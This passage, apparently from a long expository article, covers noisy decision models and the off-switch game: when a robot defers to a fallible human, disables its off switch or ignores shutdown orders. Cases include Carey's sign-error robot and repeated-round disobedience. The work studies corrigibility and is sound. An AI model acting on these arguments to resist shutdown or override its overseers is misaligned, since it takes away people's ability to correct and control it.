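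An agent whose only reason to behave well is the small chance that someone else makes a mistake may pass Selten's test and still behave well only half the time. The problem depends on the two routes being equally good when the gate is open. If the path were worth 1.9, the cyclist would almost always take the road once β was small enough.

For games with several moves, *Quantal Response Equilibria for Extensive Form Games* (1998) applies the noise separately at each decision. In generic games, the logit version selects a single sequential equilibrium, which is also perfect. It can rule out more equilibria than Selten's test does. *On the beliefs off the path* (Breitmoser, Tan and Zizzo, 2014) studies a game with several perfect equilibria but only one logit limit.

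In this version, predictions also depend on how a choice is arranged. When β is 1, a robot that chooses between working, a red cover and a blue cover will cover its switch 42 per cent of the time. If it first decides whether to fit a cover and then picks a colour, it will cover the switch 27 per cent of the time. A designer could therefore reduce mistakes by grouping the harmful options behind a single earlier decision, provided the agent's noise arises separately at each step.

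### Can quantal response explain everything?

Quantal response equilibrium fits many laboratory results better than Nash equilibrium does. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, argued that a good fit may mean very little. They proved that, in any finite game where players move once, one can reproduce any pattern of behaviour in which every action has a positive probability by choosing a suitable distribution of errors. This remains true if the errors for different actions are independent, or if they all have the same distribution, and the proof fails only when both restrictions apply.

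Goeree and colleagues give an example in which an agent chooses between options worth 1 and 2. The agent always estimates the better option's value correctly, but it overestimates the worse one by 2 with probability 0.9 and underestimates it by 18 with probability 0.1. The errors average zero, yet the agent picks the worse option nine times in ten.

In practice, most researchers assume independent errors with the same extreme-value distribution, which gives the logit formula. Haile and colleagues accept that this can rule out a lot of possible behaviour. If two players have three actions each, describing their behaviour takes four numbers, but the logit equilibria in which both players have the same β lie on a set of curves. They object that these restrictions come entirely from the assumptions about the errors rather than from the idea of noisy equilibrium.

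Goeree and colleagues replied to an early version of this argument by proposing restrictions directly on behaviour. In a regular quantal response equilibrium, the agent has some chance of choosing each option, and these probabilities change smoothly with the payoffs. Raising an option's payoff makes the agent likelier to choose it, and the agent chooses better options more often than worse ones. These conditions rule out many patterns of behaviour without assuming a particular error distribution.

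One of their examples is a coin game. The first player wins if the two players' choices match, and the second wins if they differ. Each win is worth 1 and each loss −1, except that the first player gets 9 if both choose heads. In the Nash equilibrium, the first player still chooses heads exactly half the time, because that keeps the second player indifferent. In every regular quantal response equilibrium, the first player chooses heads at least half the time, and the second chooses heads between one sixth and one half of the time. These ranges cover only a sixth of all possible pairs of probabilities. In experiments, people lean towards the bigger prize, as predicted.

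The theory can also fail to fit people's actual choices. *S Equilibrium* (2023) describes a game in which no regular quantal response equilibrium can reproduce them. *Testing the Quantal Response Hypothesis* (2019) tested a version with random payoff errors on games much like the coin game. The test rejected that version for the subjects' pooled choices, but for more than half of the subjects individually, it did not. In *Rank-dependent choice equilibrium*, Goeree, Holt and colleagues have since tried to answer the complaints about arbitrary formulas by predicting a set of outcomes instead of a single one.

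Monotonicity, the condition that an agent is more likely to choose better options, can fail when some options are harder to judge than others. Goeree and colleagues describe three options worth 1, 2 and 3, where the agent judges the first very inaccurately but not the other two. The agent chooses the first option fairly often, because it sometimes greatly overestimates that option's value, and almost never chooses the second. An agent could overestimate an unfamiliar action in the same way.

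Even when monotonicity holds, it may not determine the outcome. In the earlier game with the disastrous option Wreck, the first player prefers Down to Up if the second player slips to Left less than twice as often as to Wreck. Monotonicity requires only that slips to Left be more common than slips to Wreck. An earlier version of *Empirical Equilibrium* (2018) shows that monotone noise can therefore support the bad equilibrium (Down, Right). Logit noise with a small β can't, because it makes slips to Left vastly more common than slips to Wreck. A safety argument that relies on logit noise here would need evidence about how much rarer slips to Wreck are than slips to Left.

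### Noise that never stops

Suppose 20 people play the stag hunt repeatedly, each against all the others, and each makes the choice that would have been best against the others in the previous round. Without mistakes, a group that starts with everyone hunting stag, or everyone hunting hare, never switches.

Kandori, Mailath and Rob studied what happens when small mistakes continue indefinitely in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (1993), and Peyton Young published related work the same year. If each player does the opposite of what they intended with probability ε in every round, the group will eventually switch from either convention to the other. The share of time it spends on each convention in the long run therefore doesn't depend on where it started. An outcome that keeps a positive share of the time as ε shrinks to zero is called stochastically stable.

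Stag is the better choice only if more than three quarters of the others hunt it. If each player looks only at the other 19, it therefore takes 5 simultaneous mistakes to move the group away from stag and 16 to move it away from hare. The chance of leaving stag in a given round is then roughly proportional to ε⁵ and the chance of leaving hare to ε¹⁶, so the share of time spent hunting hare approaches 1 as mistakes get rarer.

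If each player errs 5 per cent of the time, a group of stag hunters switches to hunting hare about once in 390 rounds, while a group of hare hunters switches to hunting stag about once in 10¹⁷ rounds. If the error rate is 1 per cent, the stag hunters take about 730,000 rounds on average to switch. Stochastic stability can therefore predict the eventual outcome correctly but be a poor guide to what happens within the lifetime of a real system.

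The calculation assumes that people are equally likely to err whatever the group is doing. Bergin and Lipman (1996) questioned this in *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*. Theorists often interpret the mistakes as experiments, and people who already get the highest possible payoff have little reason to experiment. Suppose the hare hunters still err one time in 20, perhaps because they hope to find something better. If stag hunters err less often than about one time in 20,000, the group spends most of its time hunting stag.

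In the limit, the selection reverses if the stag hunters' error rate is ε raised to a power greater than 16/5. In Bergin and Lipman's example, where the two conventions are more evenly matched, any power above 1.5 is enough in a large group. They also proved more generally that small error rates that vary by state can be chosen to bring the long-run outcome arbitrarily close to any long-run prediction that was possible without mistakes. But if the rates differ across states only by constant factors, the same conventions remain stable as ε shrinks.

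Logit noise and experimentation change the error rates in opposite directions. A hunter who errs alone loses 1 unit of payoff in a group of stag hunters and 3 in a group of hare hunters, so logit noise makes the hare hunters err less and strengthens the prediction that hare hunting lasts. Predicting which convention lasts requires knowing whether people err because they are careless about small losses or because they are looking for something better.

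Players may also allow for noise when they decide what to do. Kah and Walzl's *Stochastic Stability in a Learning Dynamic with Best Response to Noisy Play* models players who learn from samples of past choices but never completely rule out any action by the others. In the long run, these players avoid weakly dominated actions. If their samples are varied enough, they end up in a set of strategies that includes those of a trembling-hand perfect equilibrium.

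### Mistakes that nobody can undo

A group that abandons the stag can go back to it, however long that takes. Permanent shutdown and permanently changed goals allow no return. If an agent enters an irreversible state with independent probability ε at each step, the probability that it has done so within n steps is

1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ.

| Error rate per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
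| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | 99.996% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

If someone corrects the mistake with probability r at each later step, the agent spends a long-run share ε/(ε + r) of its time in the bad state. With an error rate ε of 1 per cent, that share is about 2 per cent if r is 50 per cent, and 100 per cent if the mistake is never repaired.

To keep the total risk of an error below R over n decisions, the error rate per decision must be at most about R/n. A 1 per cent risk over 10,000 decisions therefore allows about one error per million decisions. Under logit noise with two options, this requires a margin of about β ln(n/R), or 13.8β. With a margin of 5β, an error is unlikely in any single decision but more likely than not within 104 decisions. The required margin grows slowly with the number of decisions, and ten times as many add only 2.3β.

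The formula also assumes that each decision carries a new chance of error. That holds for an agent that randomises because choosing precisely takes effort, but an agent that misjudges an option may misjudge it the same way every time. If one robot in a hundred permanently overvalues covering its switch, 1 per cent of the robots will have covered their switches after 100 hours. If every robot instead has a new 1 per cent chance of misjudging the choice each hour, 63 per cent will have. An observer who sees each robot make only one decision can't tell these cases apart.

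Learning can keep the total risk of an irreversible mistake low if the error rate falls fast enough. If the rate starts at 1 per cent and halves after every step, the total risk never exceeds 2 per cent. If it falls more slowly, to 1 per cent divided by the step number, a mistake is still certain eventually, but it would take around 10³⁰ steps before one was more likely than not to have happened. A proof that something happens with certainty in the long run may therefore be irrelevant to an engineer.

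When two irreversible mistakes are possible, the first to happen rules out the other. Suppose that every hour the supervisor has a 1 per cent chance of pressing the switch by accident, and the robot has a 0.1 per cent chance of covering it by accident. The robot then has about a 10/11 chance of eventually being switched off and about a 1/11 chance of becoming impossible to switch off. If both mistakes were ten times rarer, the outcome would take about ten times as long, but these odds would barely change.

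## The off-switch game when the human makes mistakes

The warehouse robot's only goal was to sort parcels, so it had no reason to consider why anyone would press its switch. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell describe a robot that tries to maximise a human's utility but is unsure what she wants, so her pressing the switch is evidence that its plan was bad.

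The robot has a single plan, which would be worth U to the human. She knows U, while the robot has only a probability distribution over its possible values. The robot moves first and has three options.

- It can act at once without consulting her, for example by disabling the switch. This is worth U.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can wait, which means telling her its plan and leaving the switch working. The result is worth U if she lets it go ahead and 0 if she presses the switch.

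Asking costs nothing, and neither does disabling the switch.

### Why the robot should wait for a rational human

A rational human presses the switch only if U is negative, so waiting is worth U when the plan is good and 0 when it is bad. Whatever U turns out to be, the robot does at least as well by waiting as by acting or by switching itself off. Waiting is therefore at least as good on average, which is the first half of the paper's Theorem 1. The second half is that waiting is strictly better than both alternatives if the robot thinks the plan could be either good or bad.

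Let E[gain] be the average of U with negative values counted as 0, and let E[loss] be the average size of the negative values with positive values counted as 0. Acting is worth E[gain] − E[loss], switching off is worth 0, and waiting for a rational human is worth E[gain]. Waiting therefore beats acting by E[loss] and beats switching off by E[gain].

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) discusses Russell's example of a digital assistant considering booking an expensive hotel for its owner. The assistant thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60. Booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If it asks, she approves with probability 0.6, and the bookings she approves are worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18. In a second version, the values run from −10 to 90, so the assistant is 90 per cent sure that she would like the hotel. Asking is then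 worth only slightly more than booking without asking, 40.5 against 40.

Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors compare their theorem to a result about free information, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds earlier versions in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson. Suppose an agent can look at some evidence e before choosing an option f. Good's theorem is

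Σ P(e) × max E[f | e] ≥ max E[f],

where the sum runs over everything the agent might see, and each maximum is over the options. The left side is the value of looking first and the right side is the value of choosing immediately. Looking can't be worse on average, because the agent could always ignore the evidence and choose what it would have chosen anyway. In the off-switch game, the human's decision is the evidence. If she is rational, the robot would never want to overrule her, so letting her decide is as good as learning her decision and then choosing freely.

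The result depends on the human's decision being related to U. If lightning switched the robot off with a fixed probability, waiting would be worth some fraction of E[U]. This is never more than the larger of E[U] and 0, which the robot can get by acting or switching itself off.

### A robot with no doubts

Suppose the robot is certain that its plan is worth 10. A rational human will approve it, so waiting and acting are both worth 10. If she presses the switch by mistake with probability ε, waiting is worth 10(1 − ε), so acting is better for every ε above zero. More generally, the paper's Corollary 1 states that if the robot is certain of U, waiting is optimal only if the human is rational.

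Acting weakly dominates waiting for the robot, because it gives the same result when the human approves and a better one when she presses the off switch. Her only possible mistake is to press, so any chance of a mistake makes acting strictly better, and the equilibrium in which the robot waits is not trembling-hand perfect. The same is true under logit noise, because her chance of rejecting a plan worth 10 is 1/(1 + exp(10/β)), which is tiny when β is small but never zero.

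If the robot is certain that the plan is bad, it is indifferent between waiting and switching itself off. If the human might approve the plan by mistake, the robot prefers to switch itself off, which is a much less worrying way for the result to fail.

*The Off-Switch Game* argues that it is sensible for a robot not to let some humans decide whether to switch it off. For example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch, because the car knows what it is supposed to do and the toddler is likely to press the switch for no good reason.

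A robot that is nearly certain also becomes vulnerable to its own mistakes, even when the human makes none. In the second hotel example, asking beats booking by only 0.5. If the assistant chooses with logit noise and β = 1, it books without asking about 38 per cent of the time. Greater confidence shrinks the margin further and pushes this share towards, but not past, a half, so the robot can't be relied on to ask.

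### Mistakes that ignore the stakes

Most robots will have some doubt about their plans, and then waiting can tolerate some human error. Suppose the human makes the wrong choice with probability ε whatever is at stake. She lets a good plan go ahead with probability 1 − ε and a bad one with probability ε, so waiting is worth

(1 − ε)E[gain] − εE[loss].

Acting is still worth E[gain] − E[loss]. If the plan looks good on average, the robot should therefore wait only while

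ε < E[loss]/(E[gain] + E[loss]) = E[loss]/E[|U|].

Here |U| is the absolute value of the stake. This is the same tolerance formula as in the warehouse example. Waiting is worth E[loss] more than acting if the human never errs, and E[gain] less if she always does.

If the plan has negative expected value, the robot compares waiting with switching itself off, and E[gain] replaces E[loss] in the numerator of the fraction. The robot can tolerate the most human error when the expected gain and loss are equal. It should then wait for any human who is right more than half the time.

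In the first hotel example, the expected loss is 8 and the expected stake is 26, so the assistant should ask as long as its owner errs less than 31 per cent of the time. In the second, the expected loss is 0.5 and the expected stake is 41, so the formula gives a limit of around 1.2 per cent, which matches Neth's figure.

That limit is surprisingly low. The assistant should skip asking even if her chance of making a mistake is much smaller than the 10 per cent chance it gives to her disliking the hotel, because a bad booking loses only 5 on average, while wrongly rejecting a good one loses 45.

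A normal distribution gives the same pattern. The table shows the formula's results for the game's payoffs when beliefs have a standard deviation of 1.

| Mean of the robot's belief | Chance that the plan is bad | Highest tolerable error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 7.1% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 0.42% |
| 3 | 0.13% | 0.013% |

If the robot's belief about the value of its action is normally distributed with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1, it will defer to the human only if the human makes a mistake in no more than about one in 7,900 decisions. A human with good judgement may be reliable enough for an uncertain robot to defer to, but no human could realistically be reliable enough for a very confident one.

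Good's theorem still holds in all these cases, because information is still worth having. But a robot that defers, as well as getting information, gives up the option of going ahead after the human says no. Neth illustrates this with an error rate of 2 per cent in the second hotel example. Deferring is then worth slightly less than 40. Listening to the owner and then choosing freely is worth exactly 40, because the assistant would book the hotel whatever she said.

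The robot stops deferring to the human at the same error rate at which it would start to overrule her, because waiting and acting lead to different results only when she presses the off switch. If the robot would still expect the plan to be good after seeing her press the switch, it has no reason to let her stop the plan.

Neth also points out that Good's theorem assumes the agent is certain it will update its beliefs correctly. Exact updating is computationally intractable in general, so an advanced robot should allow for some chance that it will update incorrectly. A robot that does so can sometimes rationally refuse free information. This could undermine the argument for deferring to the human if the robot must interpret her decision before choosing for itself. It matters less if her decision takes effect automatically.

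### Mistakes that depend on the stakes

The second half of the paper uses logit noise, so the human mostly makes mistakes about plans that matter little. Let π(U) be the probability that she lets a plan worth U go ahead, and let π′ be its slope, the rate at which that probability rises as the plan gets better. For a normal belief with mean μ and standard deviation σ, Theorem 2 says that waiting beats the robot's best alternative by

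Δ = σ²E[π′] − |μ| Pr(correction).

A correction is a human decision that goes against the robot's best guess. The human corrects the robot by pressing the switch when the plan looks good on average, or by letting the robot go ahead when the plan looks bad.

The first term is the benefit of corrections that depend on the plan's true value. It is larger when the human is better at telling good plans from bad ones, and when the robot is more uncertain, which leaves more for her to correct. The second term is the expected loss if corrections came at random. Each one would stop the robot from doing what it thinks best, losing |μ| of value on average. If the human approved every plan with the same probability, π′ would be zero and only this loss would remain.

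The proof is short. If μ is positive, waiting changes the result only when the human presses, so Δ = −E[U(1 − π(U))]. For a normal variable and any smooth function f that doesn't grow too fast,

E[U f(U)] = μE[f(U)] + σ²E[f′(U)].

Setting f to 1 − π gives the theorem. The paper's own proof and its formula for Corollary 1 both swap the cases for positive and negative means, but this doesn't affect either result.

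As a simple example, suppose the robot thinks its plan is worth 10 with probability 0.9 and −10 with probability 0.1. Acting then has an expected value of 8. If the human errs with probability e, waiting for her decision is worth 9 − 10e, which is more than 8 only if e is below 0.1. Under logit noise, e is 1/(1 + exp(10/β)), so waiting is better only if β is below 10/ln 9, or about 4.55.

The 10 per cent limit equals the chance that the plan is bad. When all mistakes are equally serious, the robot should wait exactly when the human is less likely to be wrong than the robot would be if it acted.

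The same comparison gives a simple rule for normal beliefs. Suppose the robot knew that its plan was worth either u or −u, but not which. With a positive mean, the chance that the plan was the bad one would be 1/(1 + exp(2μu/σ²)). The human's error rate for a plan with that stake is 1/(1 + exp(u/β)). She is more reliable than the robot at every size of stake if 1/β is greater than 2μ/σ², and less reliable at every size if it is smaller. Allowing for negative means as well, the robot should wait exactly when

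β < σ²/(2|μ|).

With a standard deviation of 1, the largest tolerable β is 0.5 when the mean is 1, 0.25 when it is 2, and about 0.17 when it is 3. At each of these limits, the human's overall error rate equals the chance that the plan is bad. With a mean of 1, she can err up to 16 per cent of the time under logit noise, but only 7.1 per cent if her mistakes ignore the stakes. With a mean of 3, the limit under logit noise is about ten times the other. An engineer who wrongly assumes that people rarely make costly mistakes could therefore greatly overestimate how readily the robot will wait.

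Some recent evidence suggests that this assumption can be badly wrong. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of people supervising a coding agent that asks for permission before it runs commands. Anthropic replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of the 1,053 paid testers (13.6 per cent) rejected it. Testers caught about 17 per cent of these commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

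Logit noise can't produce this result at any β, because with two options its error rate never exceeds 50 per cent. The testers probably approved commands without understanding what they would do, whereas the human in the off-switch game always knows U. They were also working in a test environment rather than on their own projects, so a mistake would have had little effect on them. Anthropic was using the study to argue for an automated check, which blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

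When people reject good and bad plans at different rates, the robot should wait if

(share of bad plans rejected) × E[loss] > (share of good plans rejected) × E[gain].

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) allows for such differences and for any belief. Anthropic reports that people reject 3 per cent of requests in ordinary use. If all of those were good commands and people caught 13.6 per cent of the bad ones, asking would be worthwhile only if the robot's expected loss were at least 22 per cent of its expected gain. If its belief were normally distributed, the robot would stop asking once the mean was more than about 0.6 standard deviations above zero. If people caught only 5 per cent of the bad commands, it would stop at about 0.2. These figures are rough because the two rejection rates come from different groups of people, but they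 suggest that even a fairly uncertain robot has little reason to ask an inattentive human.

### Whether the noise or the doubt disappears first

The condition β < σ²/(2|μ|) has opposite implications depending on what stays fixed. If the robot's uncertainty σ stays fixed while the human becomes more reliable, β eventually falls below the limit and the robot waits. If her reliability stays fixed while the robot keeps learning, σ shrinks until the robot stops waiting. When both noise and uncertainty are zero, the two options are tied, so a theorem about that case doesn't show whether a real robot with a small amount of each would wait.

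Suppose the mean and standard deviation of the robot's initial belief about U are both 1. The robot then takes independent readings of U, each with a random error of standard deviation 1. For simplicity, assume the readings average 1, so the mean doesn't change. After n readings, the variance σ² is 1/(n + 1). If the human's β is 0.05, the robot stops waiting for her at the tenth reading. If she is ten times less noisy, with a β of 0.005, the robot still stops waiting, but at the hundredth reading.

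The robot ignores her at that point even though she would wrongly reject a plan worth 1 only about twice in a billion decisions. If the robot knew that its plan was worth either 1 or −1, it would put the chance of −1 even lower, at about three in ten billion, and it is also more reliable than she is for stakes of every other size. If the robot's standard deviation halves, her β has to fall to a quarter of its previous value for her to match the robot's reliability.

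In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) found a similar pattern when a robot learns a human's preferences from a long series of her orders. They proved that the best possible robot always obeys if and only if the human is rational. If she is noisy, a robot that eventually learns her preferences ends up obeying only when her order is the best one. In their simulations, where she chose among ten actions with a β of 2, the robot's obedience fell over time towards the share of her orders that were best.

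By then the robot still does what the human says much of the time, but only because her orders match what it would do anyway. If she is noisier, the robot has more to gain from disobeying her in the long run, but it takes longer to realise that gain because it learns from her more slowly.

*The Off-Switch Game* avoids this kind of learning by making the human's decision the robot's only source of evidence. It acknowledges that a robot with other sources might disable its switch, learn what it needs to know, and only then decide whether to go ahead. In the example with values of 10 and −10, a robot that could learn the true value this way without any loss would get 9 on average. Waiting for a rational human is also worth 9, so the two options are again tied. If the human errs 5 per cent of the time, waiting is worth only 8.5, and the robot should disable the switch.

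### When the robot is wrong to be sure

If the robot's beliefs are accurate, its refusal to wait benefits the human on average, by her own standards. Milli and colleagues give the example of a car that shouldn't let a child accidentally turn on manual driving. By this argument, a robot that stops deferring once it has learned enough is doing what its designers should want.

Neth objects that this defeats the purpose of the game. Designers wanted a robot that would defer even if they hadn't specified human preferences correctly in advance. If the human never errs, the theorem guarantees this whenever the robot believes its plan could be either good or bad. If she might err, whether the robot defers depends on its initial beliefs about her preferences, which may be just as hard to get right as the preferences themselves. Neth notes that for any error rate above zero, some possible robot would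 be confident enough to ignore her. Some of the robot's plans may also be irreversible, so even a single failure to defer could be disastrous.

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, gives an example in which the robot's confidence comes from a programming error. The robot can take a safe path worth 1 or a risky path worth 2 or −50 with equal probability. The human knows the risky path's actual value and can order a shutdown, worth 0, after the robot starts on it. One robot in ten has a sign error in its reward function and believes the risky path is worth either 2 or 54.

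The faulty robot is therefore certain that it should carry on, like the robot in Corollary 1. It also believes that the human makes mistakes, though in fewer than 1 per cent of her decisions. When she orders it to shut down, it concludes that the order is a mistake and ignores it. As a result, she loses 50 in one game out of twenty, or 2.5 on average, which is more than the 2 she could gain at best. If the robot were hard-coded to obey the order, she could get 0.9 on average.

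The robot's fault is an error about goals, not decision noise, but the human's noise gives the robot a reason to dismiss the evidence that would have exposed the error. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* also finds that, when the human is boundedly rational, the robot leaves its off switch alone only if it is uncertain. In *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on human override, deference similarly depends on both well-calibrated uncertainty in the robot and sufficiently rational decisions by the human.

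### The price of keeping a robot in doubt

A designer could try to prevent overconfidence by making the robot less certain than the evidence warrants. *The Off-Switch Game* calculates the loss this would cause. In its example, a designer builds a robot for customers with varying preferences, and each customer gives the robot a noisy estimate of what its plan is worth to them. The designer can keep the robot more uncertain by making it treat these estimates as less reliable than they are.

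Making the robot more uncertain strengthens its incentive to wait. But the robot is most valuable to its customers when its uncertainty matches the evidence, and any more makes it less useful. The loss grows when the robot has more plans to choose from, because the extra uncertainty also makes it worse at picking the plan to propose.

The two-value example shows the trade-off for a single plan. Suppose the plan has a 90 per cent chance of being worth 10 and a 10 per cent chance of being worth −10, and the human errs 20 per cent of the time. A robot with accurate beliefs acts without waiting for the human and gets 8 on average. If the designer makes it believe that the chance of a good plan is only 70 per cent, it will wait for any human who errs less than 30 per cent of the time, so it waits for this one and gets 7 on average.

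The designer has given up 1 unit of value to keep the switch working. If the 90 per cent figure is wrong and the plan is just as likely to be bad as good, acting is worth 0 on average and waiting for the same human is worth 3.

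## Noisy humans beyond a single off-switch decision

The human in the off-switch game makes mistakes but is otherwise an unusually good supervisor. She knows exactly what the plan is worth, sees everything the robot sees, and can be consulted without penalty. She makes only one decision, and the robot knows how often she errs. Later work drops these assumptions, which often gives the robot less reason to wait for her decision.

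### Other kinds of mistake

Wängberg and colleagues assume a human who makes the better choice with probability p and the worse one otherwise. They treat her mistakes as a change of goals, so that with probability 1 − p she flawlessly pursues the opposite of what is good for her. The robot then faces a rational player whose goals it doesn't know, so ordinary game theory applies.

The robot in Wängberg and colleagues' analysis decides whether to wait using five numbers: the chance that the plan is good, the average value of a good plan and of a bad one, and the chance that the human judges correctly in each case. They say their analysis covers any pattern of human error, but the five numbers leave out whether she errs on plans with large or small values. Suppose a plan is worth −10 one time in ten, and is otherwise equally likely to be worth 1 or 19. The human's only mistake is to reject 30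 per cent of the plans worth 1. Acting is worth 8 and waiting is worth about 8.9, but their formula gives only 7.65 for waiting, because it counts each plan she wrongly rejects as a loss of 10, the average value of a good plan. The formula is accurate for trembles but undervalues waiting under logit noise.

In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon object that someone who minimises her own utility is a strange model of a fallible human. In their model, the human perceives each option's value with a normally distributed error and picks the option that looks better. She also sends the robot a list of her earlier choices, made with the same kind of error, and the robot uses it to estimate what she wants.

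Their results match those of the original game when the robot is certain or the human is rational. For the case with both noise and uncertainty, suppose the robot's belief about how much better its plan is than doing nothing has mean μ and variance K, and the human's error in comparing the two has variance V. Deferring is then worth

μΦ(μ/s) + (K/s)φ(μ/s), where s² = K + V.

Here φ is the standard normal curve and Φ is the area under it to the left of a point. The table shows the largest standard deviation of the error at which a robot with K = 1 should still defer, and the limit for logit noise.

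| Mean of the robot's belief | Normal noise | Logit noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.32 | 0.30 |

The limits are almost the same, so an engineer does not need to know which of these two kinds of noise people have. It matters far more whether people make fewer mistakes when the stakes are higher.

Asking may also carry a penalty c. A robot whose plan looks good on average should then ask only if the human's error rate is below (E[loss] − c)/E[|U|]. For the confident hotel assistant, a penalty of 0.25 halves the tolerable error rate to 0.6 per cent, and a penalty above 0.5 stops it from asking even an owner who never errs. Benavoli and his co-authors prove that any penalty stops a robot that is already certain from asking, and they advise people who value the off switch not to penalise communication.

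Another model has a human who can't distinguish options whose values differ by less than some limit, but makes no mistakes about larger differences. If her limit is 5, a robot that is certain its plan is worth 10 more than the alternative loses nothing by waiting for her, whereas under normal or logit noise she would always have some chance of rejecting the plan. When the difference is too small for her to notice, she finds both options acceptable, and the robot has to evaluate the pair of possible results. An uncertain robot may then defer if it judges the pair by the better result, but not if it judges by the worse one.

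Approximations in how the robot learns can matter as much as noise in the human's choices. In 1,000 simulations, the robot estimated the human's utility from 30 noisy choices. When it kept only its single best estimate, it never deferred. Three methods that also tracked uncertainty, some more roughly than others, led to decisions similar to one another.

### A human who cannot see everything

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) assumes a perfectly rational human who lacks some information. In its main example, she wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The robot has code for one of these versions, and only the robot knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

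| | Code for 1.0 | Code for 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the robot always asks, the human refuses on version 1.0, where running the code is worth −1 on average, and approves on version 2.0, where it is worth 2. The overall average is 1. The robot can raise this to 1.75 by asking only when it has the code for 2.0 and running the code for 1.0 without asking. She then can't block harmless code for 1.0, and when the robot does ask, she learns which code it has.

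Asking selectively is still better than always asking if the human does what she intends more than half the time. If she does the opposite with probability ε, always asking is worth 1 − 1.5ε and asking selectively is worth 1.75 − 2.5ε.

Garber and colleagues prove that the robot can always defer without loss if the human knows everything it knows, and never needs to defer if it knows everything the human knows. But a better-informed human does not always get more deference. Their counterexample has three equally likely versions, 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, and two kinds of code.

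| | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

If the human sees only the first digit of the version number, always asking is worth 1 and asking only about code B is worth 5/6. If she sees the whole number, these values rise to 7/6 and 8/6. She can then block the one disastrous combination, but only if the robot's question tells her that it has code B. The robot therefore runs code A without asking. If she makes mistakes at rate ε, asking only about code B is still better by 1/6 when she sees the whole number. When she sees only the first digit, always asking is best only if she errs less than one time in four.

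Letting the robot send the human messages solves the problem if it can pass on everything it has observed. If it can choose from only a few messages, adding one more can change it from always asking to almost never asking. Garber and colleagues also study a less sophisticated human who infers nothing from being asked. Giving her more information can still make the robot defer less, and can even leave both players worse off.

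### Several robots and one supervisor

*On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) adds a second robot. Each robot can choose for itself or let the human choose for it. The human makes the best available choice with probability p and the worst otherwise. The paper calls the system corrigible if the only Nash equilibrium is for both robots to let the human choose.

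In one example, two factory robots must each take job A or job B. Everyone gets 4 if the robots split the jobs the right way round, 1 if they split them the wrong way round, 3 if both take A and 2 if both take B. The robots don't know which way round is right. If they think the two ways are equally likely, they let the human choose as long as she errs less than one time in three. If they are 90 per cent sure, the limit is one time in 19. In general, robots with confidence q let her choose up to an error rate of (1 − q)/(1 + q), which falls to zero as they become certain.

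But when the robots are unsure whether their interests conflict, some combinations of noise and uncertainty make a robot ask for supervision more often as the human becomes less reliable. This is probably because the robots randomise, and each robot's probabilities have to keep the other indifferent between its options, so a change in the value of advice to one robot can change what the other does. So an engineer can't assume that a system that defers to a careless supervisor will also defer to a careful one.

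In another of their models, a robot defends a computer network against an attacker, and the human sees the attacker's move before giving advice. If she never errs, the robot asks her whenever it has any relevant doubt about the payoffs. If she answers at random, asking is no better than choosing alone. Averaged over many two-action games, the error rate the robot tolerates rises roughly in proportion to its uncertainty.

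### Repeated questions

Suppose a robot will run for 100 rounds and has two possible actions, one worth −1 per round and the other worth 1. It proposes the bad action, and a perfectly rational human orders it to shut down. In a one-round game, the robot would have no reason to disobey. But if it thinks the other action is equally likely to be worth 1 or −1, it ignores the order, because staying on to propose that action gives it an even chance of 99 good rounds, which is worth 49.5 on average.

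This disobedience is fairly mild, since the robot doesn't carry out the plan she rejected. She can also prevent it if she has a third answer, "wait", which rejects the plan but leaves the robot on. An order to shut down then means that the other action is bad too, so staying on is worth 0, the same as shutting down.

That is an exact tie, and slips break it. Suppose one time in a hundred the human says "off" when she means "wait", and she makes no other mistakes. After an "off", the chance that the other action is good is 1/101. With 99 rounds left, staying on to ask about that action is worth 0.98. If staying on reduced the robot's payoff by 0.1, it would obey only if she slipped less than about one time in a thousand. With more rounds left, she would have to slip even less often for it to obey.

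People are also more likely to misjudge a long plan than a single step. A robot could ask about each step separately, but that takes many more questions. For example, a step might be worth 1 with probability 0.99 and −10 with probability 0.01. Asking a perfect human about it gains 0.1 on average, and asking one who errs 5 per cent of the time gains only about 0.045. If the time and attention a question takes are worth more than that, the robot does better to go ahead without asking. People may also answer less accurately when they are asked more questions, as happened in Anthropic's study.

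One reply is that nobody wants an assistant that asks permission for everything, and that a robot only needs to ask when it has real doubts. This is reasonable if the robot has doubts in the cases where it should.

### Noise that the robot misjudges

The robot decides whether to wait based on its estimate of the human's error rate, but the results depend on her actual error rate. In the first hotel example, asking is worth 18 − 26ε and booking immediately is worth 10. If the owner errs 5 per cent of the time but the assistant thinks she errs 40 per cent of the time, it books without asking and loses 6.7 on average. If she errs 40 per cent of the time but it thinks she errs 5 per cent of the time, it asks when it shouldn't and loses 2.4 on average, though she can still stop it.

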